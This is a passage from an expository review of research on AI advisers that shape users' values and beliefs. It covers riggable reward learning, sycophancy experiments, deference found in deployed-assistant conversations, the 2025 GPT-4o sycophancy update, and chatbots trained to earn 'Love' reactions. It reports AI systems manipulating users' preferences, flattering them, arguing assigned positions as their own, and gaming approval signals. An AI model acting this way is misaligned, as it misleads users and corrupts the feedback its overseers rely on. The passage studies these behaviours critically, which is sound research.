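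When people answer twice, extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle anyway, and the chatbot always pushed ratings in that direction. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation. People found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests, though only indirectly, that they didn't notice the attempt to shift their ratings.

If an AI can change what someone wants, "do what she wants" no longer determines what it should do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might do best by soothing her worries about her health until she is happy with the fast food.

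In their formal model, a person's reward function depends on a "cognitive state" that includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state. In one example, a man named Bob would hate to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one the AI shows him −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one +100. An AI that adds up his scores as he gives them has a positive total by the third round.

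Forbidding the AI to change anybody's values would go too far, because good advice ought to change people's minds. A tutor or a therapy chatbot that left its users exactly as they were would be useless. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* warns that an AI rewarded for keeping users' views the same might stop them from changing their minds even when they want to. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* states that an AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones.

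Suppose a different man has the same numbers as Bob, and he would hate being urged to practise the piano but would come to love it. An acceptable criterion should let the AI encourage the pianist and leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria, which differ in whose judgement counts. They also discuss Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be miserable as one.

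| What the AI serves | Does it change Bob and the pianist? | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| His values at each moment | Yes, given at least three rounds | Tends to reward influence over long periods |
| His values at the end | Yes, even in one round | Ignores everything he wanted before |
| His values at the start | No | Keeps a man who already believes in conspiracies a believer, and pushes Derek into poetry |
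| The values he would have had without the AI | No | Can also push Derek into poetry |
| His values at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | No | May allow almost nothing |
| His values now, looking one round ahead | No | Can favour clickbait, which costs the user's trust later |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Only what all his possible selves prefer to inaction | No | Often allows only inaction |

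Any criterion that looks only at the scores must give the same answer for Bob and the pianist, because their scores are the same. It therefore gets one of them wrong, since the right answer is "no" for Bob and "yes" for the pianist. Carroll and colleagues make the same point more generally: telling a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. Choosing one set of values as correct avoids the problem only if someone already knows that the pianist's later self is right and Bob's is wrong.

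Current training methods resemble some of the worse rows. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training of language models on human ratings to serving a person's final values, because raters judge an answer after reading it, so the model can gain by persuading the rater. The row about clickbait also qualifies Oberman's result on short sessions. An adviser that plans only a short way ahead has less reason to make the person rely on it, but it may do harm that it would have foreseen by looking further ahead.

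### A learner that can choose its teacher

An adviser that learns the human's values while serving them can also influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. The reward is 10 for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother. This learning process is riggable, meaning that the learner's actions can change what it should expect to learn. A medical adviser might rig its learning by choosing whether to ask a patient about treatment after a cheerful or a gloomy conversation.

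A learner of this kind may also avoid asking. In a simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", and the learner had that information. But until it asked, it counted each career as half right, so it pursued the banker's money without asking. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct one. A learner that treated the parents' answer as already settled scored 0.9.

Ruling out changes to the *expected* result isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can switch the rule so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that it ends up being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is not riggable. But the program will make the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

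Armstrong and colleagues therefore also define a stronger property. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right values depend only on facts about the world that the learner's actions can't change, so asking only reveals them. They show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the AI pursue the goal that people would have given it if it had behaved in some fixed default way, for example if nobody had switched it on.

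With that default, the pianist never takes up the piano, because without the AI he would have gone on disliking it. But the construction works with any default behaviour. The AI could serve the values he would have after talking to a fair and well-informed teacher, so that changes brought about by good advice would count. Somebody then has to choose the teacher, and the AI has to predict how a hypothetical conversation would turn out. It also can't let people correct the process as it runs, because Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process allowing such corrections is riggable.

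### A limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that an AI will influence people's values and propose limiting how much. They compare a person's expected values under the AI with her expected values under a baseline policy. The gap must stay below a fixed limit at every step, and the sum of the gaps over time must stay within a second limit.

Suppose a patient's c, her dread of side effects relative to the illness, would stay at 0.6 under the baseline. The limit on the gap is 0.1 and the budget is 1. An adviser that helps her reach and keep a c of 0.55 stays within the limit, but the gap of 0.05 counts in every round, so the budget runs out after 20 rounds. The formula therefore penalizes lasting changes most, even though a good lesson should last. If her considered view would be 0.3, she can't reach it within the limit, however gradually she changes,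 unless the baseline moves too.

The gap can also miss harmful influence because it compares only averages. If an adviser tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower her c by 0.2, the measured influence would be zero. The chess program's trick works the same way. Comparing the full distribution of outcomes under the two policies would fix this.

How much the AI is allowed to change a person therefore depends largely on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. The AI can then change a pupil about as much as a tutor would, which is a sensible reply to the objection about good advice. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence.

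Another of their conditions, that the AI must not increase the factual errors on which someone's preferences rest, does better on the test. It protects Bob if the conspiracy theories are false, and it lets the AI encourage the pianist. The two cases differ under this condition because it depends on whether the men's beliefs are true, which their scores leave out. But it doesn't protect against flattery, or against a selection of true statements that leaves someone's factual beliefs no less accurate, so Alice's assistant might still soothe her without telling her anything false.

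### Judging how a change came about

Another approach looks at how someone's mind changed instead of how far. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real conversations and also looks for signs of deference. It doesn't count a change as distortion if the user reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and feels the result represents her own values. The pianist could pass this test, and so might a contented Bob, if he had thought about the theories at length and now felt they were his own. Teng and colleagues' participants gave no sign of feeling manipulated either.

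Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* says that probably no one has a fully worked-out theory of manipulation. The distinction also matters for learning. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should give a person's later answers more weight if her moral preferences have changed for legitimate reasons, but treat the variation as noise if they only fluctuate. Her answers alone may not show which has happened.

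The Cosmos Institute describes a more concrete standard, DeliberationBench, which compares an AI's influence with that of deliberative polling. In such a poll, a sample of citizens state their views before and after reading and discussing balanced material. This provides a measured baseline in which people are expected to change their minds. It suits questions of public policy, which many people can deliberate on together, but nobody can run such a poll on a personal question, such as whether a particular man should take up the piano.

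## Controlled experiments with language models and with people

The limit on what a biased adviser can convey applies to people who work out their best replies to each other. Economists began testing it on people long before language models could act as the adviser. In the experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006), one player saw one of five possible numbers, hidden from the other player, and sent a message about it. The other player then chose an action.

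As the theory predicts, the messages carried less information when the players' aims were further apart. Average payoffs were also very close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But the messages revealed more about the hidden number than they would in that equilibrium, a pattern that Cai and Wang call overcommunication.

*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* summarises a 2020 survey in which Blume, Lai and Lim drew the same two conclusions from about 25 years of such experiments. Senders added something to the hidden number and sent the result, whereas the theory predicts that they would report intervals.

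One explanation is that people follow the chain of reasoning that made exact reports impossible in the dose model, but stop after a step or two. An adviser who doesn't think strategically reports the exact dose, one who expects the patient to believe the report adds the bias once, and one who expects her to subtract the bias adds it twice. Economists call this level-k reasoning, where k counts the steps. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, sorted Taiwanese players into these levels and again found overcommunication. The same people came closer to equilibrium when the hidden number had three possible values instead of five, so they were probably open partly because the reasoning was difficult.

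Exaggeration also fooled some receivers. In equilibrium, an adviser can't raise the average dose, because a patient whose beliefs are right on average takes 0.5 on average whatever the adviser says. But *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* found in Cai and Wang's data that senders shifted the receivers' average choice in every version of the experiment.

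### Language models as advisers

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight language models play the adviser in the dose model. In each prompt, they gave the language model the right answer to six decimal places, its bias b and the payoff formulas, and asked it for one message to the receiver. They told the model to maximise its own payoff in some prompts, stressed honesty in others, and did neither in the rest.

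Four of the models reason at length before they answer (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) and four don't (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B). The researchers collected 39,569 messages. They left Llama out of the pooled results because 16 per cent of its replies broke the format rules.

To measure information, they divided the possible answers into 20 equal ranges. A message that always identified the right range would carry 4.32 bits. The table shows what share of this maximum the messages carried:

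| Bias b | Intervals in the best equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 100% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

The models' messages became less informative as the bias grew, as people's did, but they always carried far more information than they would in equilibrium. The typical message was the right answer plus b. At b = 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of that sum, so nearly all the messages written under the honesty prompt must have been inflated too. The inflation was constant, so a receiver could subtract it. This made the messages informative, which is a weaker property than being truthful.

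Adding b once is the best reply to a listener who believes every number, so the models behaved like a person who reasons one step ahead. A patient who believed every number would still do fairly well. At b = 0.12, her squared error would be b², or 0.0144, compared with an average of 0.0352 in the best equilibrium.

The models had little reason to do anything else. The receiver was a statistical program that the researchers fitted to each model's messages afterwards, so it could learn that "0.62" meant 0.50. The adviser's expected loss is again the receiver's plus b², so the adviser does best against this receiver by revealing everything. At b = 0.12, a fully revealing adviser has an expected loss of 0.0144, compared with 0.0496 for one that reports only the equilibrium interval. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't show what the models would do if vagueness lowered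 their expected loss.

Some of the models were able to send vague messages when prompted. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four models almost never did. The formula for the intervals is standard and was very likely in the training data, so these results don't prove that the models derived it.

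In a further test, the prompt specified more intervals than any equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named a true equilibrium interval in 9 to 35 per cent of messages. The other models did so in at most 2 per cent, so their earlier success may have come partly from following instructions.

The analysis also shows how much a measure of information depends on the program that reads the messages. The researchers' original program read "Interval 7" as the number 7, so it classed GPT-5.5 as using only two intervals. GPT-5.5 had in fact stated all seven equilibrium intervals to six decimal places in most of its messages at b = 0.01. The researchers found the mistake by checking the wording of the messages.

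Every model's bias came from a line in the prompt. A bias acquired in training, for example because users rewarded the model for recommending treatment, might not shift the model's advice by a constant amount that someone could subtract.

### An adviser that leans the user's way

A chatbot's bias can point in different directions for different people. Language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with users, flatter them and supply arguments for what they already want to do. If people take this at face value, those who start on opposite sides of a question should end up further apart.

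In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment with 1,510 American adults. Each participant faced ten out of 30 decisions that economists often study, such as how much to invest in shares or how much money to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had either ordinary instructions or extra instructions to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

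The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, but it still brought people's choices closer together. Without a chat, the choices of people leaning in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average, and a chat with the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations. With the extra instructions, 77 per cent of the chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as without a chat. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82 per cent had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would drive people apart.

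Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple model to explain this. The AI has some evidence s about the best answer. It likes to please the user but dislikes misrepresenting its evidence, so it reports s + β to someone who leans up and s − β to someone who leans down, where β is its degree of sycophancy. A rational user subtracts the amount of sycophancy she expects, which is right on average. A naive user expects too little. If both users expect β̂ and give the AI's evidence a weight of w, the gap between them changes by

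w × [2(β − β̂) − initial gap].

Suppose one user's best guess is 1 and the other's is −1, an initial gap of 2, and w is 0.2. If β is 0.5 and both users correctly expect this, the gap shrinks to 1.6. If both expect no sycophancy, it shrinks only to 1.8. The gap grows only if they underestimate β by more than half the initial gap. If β is 1.5 and they expect no sycophancy, it grows to 2.2.

This AI dislikes misrepresenting its evidence, so its messages aren't cheap talk in the strict sense. It can therefore keep adding the same amount, whereas an adviser in the dose model would always gain by exaggerating a little more. The models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested also added a constant, so the assumption is at least plausible.

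Two of the results fit the model. Unusually strong sycophancy weakened the convergence, and people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, as they would if they had learned from experience to discount flattery. This support is indirect, because frequent users may differ from other people in many ways.

It is also unclear how far the convergence was an improvement. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors fell by 0.12 standard deviations, so they did learn something. In the other tasks, they became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. They may have learned something useful, but a chatbot that drew everyone towards its own view could also have made them more confident. The chats were short and mostly concerned impersonal choices, and Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identities are involved.

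Users rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were slightly less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models. Every model supported users more often than it opposed them, but since 2024 newer models have been no more sycophantic than older ones.

### How far a recommendation moves a belief

The model of rational users assumes that they combine advice with their own opinion by Bayes' rule. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured how people do this. DGP stands for data-generating process, which here is the way the AI arrives at its messages. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces each. For each face, participants stated the probability that the person pictured was over 21, saw an AI's verdict, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely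 Under 21", and could then revise their answer. More accurate answers gave a better chance of a $6 bonus.

About half the participants knew nothing about the AI. The others learned how often it was right: about 83 per cent of the time for people over 21 and 70 per cent for people under 21. These rates make it possible to calculate what Bayes' rule implies. The verdict "over 21" is 0.83/0.30, or 2.8, times as likely for someone who is over 21 as for someone who isn't. The last column below uses these rates and assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's own:

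| Average belief before that the person is over 21 | AI's verdict | Average belief after | Belief by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Over 21 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| about 0.45 | Over 21 | about 0.53 | 0.69 |
| about 0.55 | Under 21 | about 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 0.98 | Under 21 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

People who were nearly certain changed their estimates much too far when the AI contradicted them, and people who were unsure changed theirs much too little. When the AI agreed with them, people mostly kept their original estimates. On average, those who already put the probability of "over 21" above 0.62 did not change their estimate when the AI gave that verdict, although Bayes' rule would raise an estimate of 0.70 to 0.87.

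The large moves are more reasonable than they look. People's first judgements fell on the right side of 50 per cent only 62 per cent of the time, so many of those who claimed near-certainty were overconfident and had good reason to back down when contradicted. Kovach and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people's true beliefs could be less extreme than the ones they reported. Even so, the version of Bayes' rule they tested, which permits several common distortions, fitted the data worse than two non-Bayesian rules. Under one of these, a person keeps her belief if it already agrees with the recommendation, and otherwise moves part of the way to the nearest belief that does.

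The people who knew nothing about the AI had no single correct Bayesian response, because it depended on what they assumed about the AI. But the people who saw the AI's success rates alongside every verdict revised their beliefs in much the same way as those who knew nothing. A person needs to know the adviser's rule to interpret its messages correctly, but this experiment suggests that knowing the rule isn't enough.

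After the advice, people's judgements were right 66 per cent of the time. They would have scored 76 per cent by always following the AI, so they achieved less than a third of the possible improvement. Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Only 44 per cent passed all four tests that the researchers used to describe the general pattern.

These errors also matter to an adviser that infers values from choices. Suppose a patient thinks her chance of illness is 0.45 and responds to a message as these participants did to "over 21". Bayes' rule would raise her estimate to 0.69, but she raises it only to about 0.53. If she then refuses treatment, an adviser that assumes she follows Bayes' rule will conclude that her c is above 0.69, when her refusal shows only that it is above about 0.53.

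### Liking the adviser and following it

Two experiments suggest that users' opinions of an assistant are a poor predictor of whether its advice changes what they do. Developers often judge assistants by these opinions.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the question with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Of the 572 people in the final sample, about 420 decided how much to donate and the rest gave advice.

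People rated the AI higher than the human advisers for rationality, trustworthiness and the quality of its advice, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

This may be because the AI and the human advisers gave similar advice. When they named a sum, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. But when the researchers put the donation decision directly to the model, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it adapted to the user, so its suggestions were close to what another participant would have said. Testing a model on its own may therefore give the wrong idea of the advice people will receive from it.

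The sample was too small to show that the AI had no effect. From the reported figures, people given AI advice could plausibly have donated anything from £10 less to £1 more than those given no advice. Only 64 per cent of those with a human adviser believed the adviser was human, although the donation results were the same when the researchers looked only at those who did.

Comparing averages can also miss opposite changes that cancel out. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot lowered choices by 0.11 standard deviations among people who leaned towards a higher choice and raised them by 0.10 among people who leaned towards a lower one. If the two groups were equally large, the average would hardly move. The donation experiment could likewise show no change if the AI led generous donors to give less and stingy donors to give more.

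In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) found the opposite, that behaviour changed but opinions of the AI didn't. They asked 240 American investors to rank three real but anonymous drug companies as long-term investments. Each person then discussed the ranking with an AI running on GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. The researchers had assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of the person's own, and told it to argue for that ranking as its own judgement.

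For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to facts about them, such as their job, age, income and values. For an overlapping half, it matched its writing style to their personality, so a quarter of the participants got both.

Tying the arguments to the person's life increased the share of people who changed their ranking, from 35 to 59 per cent. The researchers also measured the distance between each person's ranking and the AI's, on a scale from 0 to 4, by adding up how many places apart the two rankings put each company. The average distance was 2.65 at the start, and fell by 1.48 with personal arguments and by 0.98 without them. Matching the person's style had no reliable effect.

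People who heard personal arguments said the AI had influenced them more. But they did not rate it as significantly more correct, intelligent, trustworthy or likeable, and they were no more eager to use it again.

The AI's ranking was unrelated to the companies' merits, and the evidence it cited was already on the screen. People who moved towards its ranking were therefore responding to which arguments it chose and how it framed them, though being reminded of a fact can be useful too. They invested no money in the companies, and the study didn't follow them afterwards.

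### Why advice moved some choices more than others

The two experiments are compatible because the advisers had different instructions. The AI in the stock experiment had instructions to defend a fixed position, whereas the one in the donation experiment had no position to defend and drifted towards the user's. The chatbots in Teng and colleagues' study, which did change people's moral ratings, also had instructions to argue for a position.

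The decisions also differed. People probably know how generous they want to be better than they know which of three unfamiliar companies to prefer, and the donors were dividing money they might really win. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer, which counts against concluding that advice works on questions of fact and fails on questions of value. An experiment that gave the same people the same decision, with an adviser that pushes and with one that doesn't, would separate these explanations better than comparing studies can.

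Satisfaction scores are a poor guide to an adviser's influence. They rose in the donation experiment without a detectable change in behaviour, and did not change in the stock experiment even though behaviour did. In the donation experiment, people who found their adviser more sycophantic also found it less manipulative, whether the adviser was a person or an AI.

### Telling an AI what you want, or showing it

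Ellis and Huang (2026) studied learning in the opposite direction, from the human to the AI. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, they compared how well an AI could predict people's choices from their written instructions and from their earlier choices. The final sample was 267 Americans. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them, with a financial incentive to make the instructions useful. The participants then chose from 13 new pairs themselves. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 was given only a person's first 13 choices, another was given only her instructions, and each predicted her new choices.

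| What the AI saw | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her choices on two easy pairs | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from her choices | 73% |
| All 13 of her choices | 74% |

The AI did slightly better with a person's choices than with her instructions. Most of its success came from knowing what people in general prefer, to which her instructions added six percentage points and her choices nine. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75 per cent, so the AI made about as much use of them as that model did.

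Two choices between lotteries were enough to match the written instructions, as long as the choices weren't easy. Together they carry at most 2 bits of information, whereas the average set of instructions was 239 characters long. In the easy pairs, one lottery was clearly better for almost anyone, so the AI learned little about the person from the choice. This fits Laidlaw and Russell's theory, which predicts that people reveal more about their values in close decisions than in obvious ones.

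The limit seems to come from what people write rather than from language itself. Claude's description of a person's preferences, written from the same 13 choices, predicted about as well as the choices did. It was more than six times as long as the typical human description and contained much more about expected value. GPT-5.4's descriptions predicted no better than the human ones.

Instructions worked worst for people whose choices broke the usual rules of rational choice. Suppose someone can have a smaller prize for certain or a larger prize with probability 0.8. Dividing both probabilities by four gives 0.25 and 0.20. Someone who maximises expected utility must make the same choice both times, but many people take the certain prize the first time and the larger prize the second. Ellis and Huang gave people four chances to show this or a related reversal. For people who showed none, instructions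 and choices worked about equally well. Each reversal lowered the success rate by 4.1 percentage points for instructions and by 2.6 for choices. Such preferences are probably harder to describe, although they still show up in what people do.

People were poor judges of which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of participants, instructions for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. When participants had to hand their decisions to one of the two AIs, 56 per cent of those without a tie picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. Most picked the AI they expected to do better, but their expectations were wrong. Those who relied on their instructions believed that these worked better than their choices, when on average their choices worked better.

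When the two kinds of evidence conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. The same person could therefore get different decisions from two assistants that had the same information about her.

The lotteries were a favourable case for learning from choices. Each came with its exact probabilities, so the AI didn't have to work out whether a refusal reflected a person's beliefs or her values. Nobody had advised the person beforehand, and the new choices closely resembled the old ones. But the instructions were a single message that the AI couldn't ask about. An adviser that could ask "would you give up a certain $10 for an even chance of $25?" might get the benefits of both methods, but Ellis and Huang didn't test one.

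### Which assumptions survive

Both people and language models convey less as their aims move away from the listener's, which is the theory's most basic prediction. But neither behaves as the interval equilibrium describes. Most senders exaggerated by a roughly predictable amount and revealed more than the theory allows, so its limits are too pessimistic for the advisers in these tests. Those limits might still apply to a model trained to benefit from a listener who adjusts to it.

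Commitment also works roughly as the theory predicts. In a laboratory game that Frechette (2017) presented, senders used their power to fix a rule in advance, and receivers understood how to respond. When messages couldn't be verified, commitment made them more informative. More demanding receivers got more information, as the patient with the higher c did from the clinic's adviser. But senders with unverifiable messages conveyed less information than the theory predicts, so people don't overcommunicate in every setting.

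The experiments give less support to the assumptions about listeners. Most of the theorems assume a person who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and knows how her adviser chooses its messages. Conlon and Schwardmann's users give this assumption some support, since on average they behaved as if they discounted flattery. However, Kovach and colleagues' participants departed from Bayes' rule even when they knew the AI's success rates, and Rahman and colleagues' investors moved towards a ranking that carried no information. The guarantee that a rational listener can't expect to lose by hearing advice doesn't apply to people who respond to how an argument is framed.

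The experiments support the idea that close decisions reveal the most about values. They cast doubt on the assumption that a person who wants to help the AI can simply report her preferences. Ellis and Huang's participants had every reason to be honest, and honesty is provably the best policy with an AI that shares the person's goal. But the proof assumes that people can put their preferences into words, which the participants found difficult.

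## Records of deployed assistants

In most of the experiments, people talked to an AI for a few minutes about a question the researchers had chosen. Records of real use cover people who brought their own problems. These records contain the assistant's advice and the user's responses, such as replies, ratings and decisions to keep or delete what the assistant wrote.

### How often people hand over their judgement

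In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, language models did the reading. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on several four-step scales. Three of the scales describe deference:

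| Level | Judging right and wrong | Deciding what to do | How she treats the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AI helps her clarify her own values | She keeps full control | As a tool or an equal |
| Mild | She occasionally asks its opinion | She asks for input on minor decisions | As an expert on some subjects |
| Moderate | She regularly asks it to judge | She regularly hands over some decisions | As knowing better than she does |
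| Severe | She leaves moral judgement to it | She hands over many decisions in many areas | As an authority she submits to |

Another scale covers distorted beliefs, from a small error that the AI leaves uncorrected to a delusion that it confirms.

*Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the study, reports severe potential to distort the user's beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, value judgements in one in 2,100, and decisions in one in 6,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

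These figures measure potential, because a transcript seldom shows what the user valued or what she did next. Clear signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720. Signs that someone had acted against her own values appeared in 0.018 per cent, or about 270. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message the AI drafted, then came back to say she regretted it. Both counts are probably too low, since most people who regret following advice have no reason to return and say so.

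Most of these users had asked for verdicts on other people and scripts for what to say, and they rarely pushed back when the assistant provided them. This looks like the reliance in Oberman's model, but single conversations can't show whether the assistant's earlier messages built it up.

### How users rated those conversations

Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgements or decisions.

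The share was also above average when the user had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when she had visibly acted against her values. This is probably because people in the second group had often noticed the problem and said so, while most of those with false beliefs still held them. A rating can therefore reveal only harm that the user has recognised.

The ratings don't prove that people liked these conversations *because* the AI took over. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more restrained answer.

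Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which reply people would prefer, instead of directly on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts that they had designed to invite deference. Choosing the highest-scoring reply didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much. This preference model therefore didn't reproduce users' apparent preference for such answers, but using it didn't make them much less common either.

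### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards them. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed on their own.

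User approval then helped the model pass review. Users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to some users and compare them with the rest. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. The Decoder, reporting on an investigation by the New York Times, writes that this version won because people came back more often.

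OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions and then restored an earlier version of the model. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results look good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

### Why approval is weak evidence of values

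A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a message, based on what she believed after reading it. To treat the rating as evidence of her values, the adviser must also assume that she could tell whether the message served them.

A made-up example shows how much this assumption matters. Someone shows an assistant a weak business plan, and the assistant praises it. She may want encouragement whatever the plan is like, or she may want an honest verdict. The assistant considers these equally likely. If she wants encouragement, she approves of the praise 90 per cent of the time. The assistant assumes that someone who wants honesty would approve of it only 10 per cent of the time. After one thumbs-up, it puts the chance that she wants encouragement at

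0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 per cent.

But she asked because she didn't know whether the plan was good. If she wants honesty and mistakes the praise for an honest verdict, she may approve 80 per cent of the time. After one approval, the correct probability that she wants encouragement is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53 per cent. After three, it is 59 per cent, but the assistant calculates 99.9 per cent.

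Reinforcement learning doesn't calculate these probabilities, but rewarding whatever people approve of will still produce more praise, as if the system had drawn the wrong conclusion. The person's response, like the patient's refusal of treatment, mixes what she believes with what she wants.

Ratings also depend on who responds. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) warns that people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied, so a simple average can be 40 to 50 percentage points off the system's true quality. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 1 per cent of them click, as do 5 per cent of the dissatisfied. That gives 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 44 per cent instead of 80. A developer who knew the click rates could correct this, but would still know only how satisfied users were, and the case of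 the business plan shows that a user can be satisfied with bad advice.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta tested what happens when a model learns from approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in how much weight they gave to a predicted "Love" reaction, a heart that users attach to about one message in a thousand. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

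| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, and the most heavily trained version sometimes did so turn after turn. A separate model trained on expert judgements produced the helpfulness score, so the drop in that score doesn't directly show that users got less help.

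Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Asking is often the easiest way for an adviser to find out what someone wants, so training on one signal of users' wishes can make the adviser worse at collecting others.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later. This correlation between people doesn't show that a model which earns more hearts will keep more users. And if people also came back more often to the sycophantic GPT-4o, a user's return doesn't reliably show that the advice was good for them.

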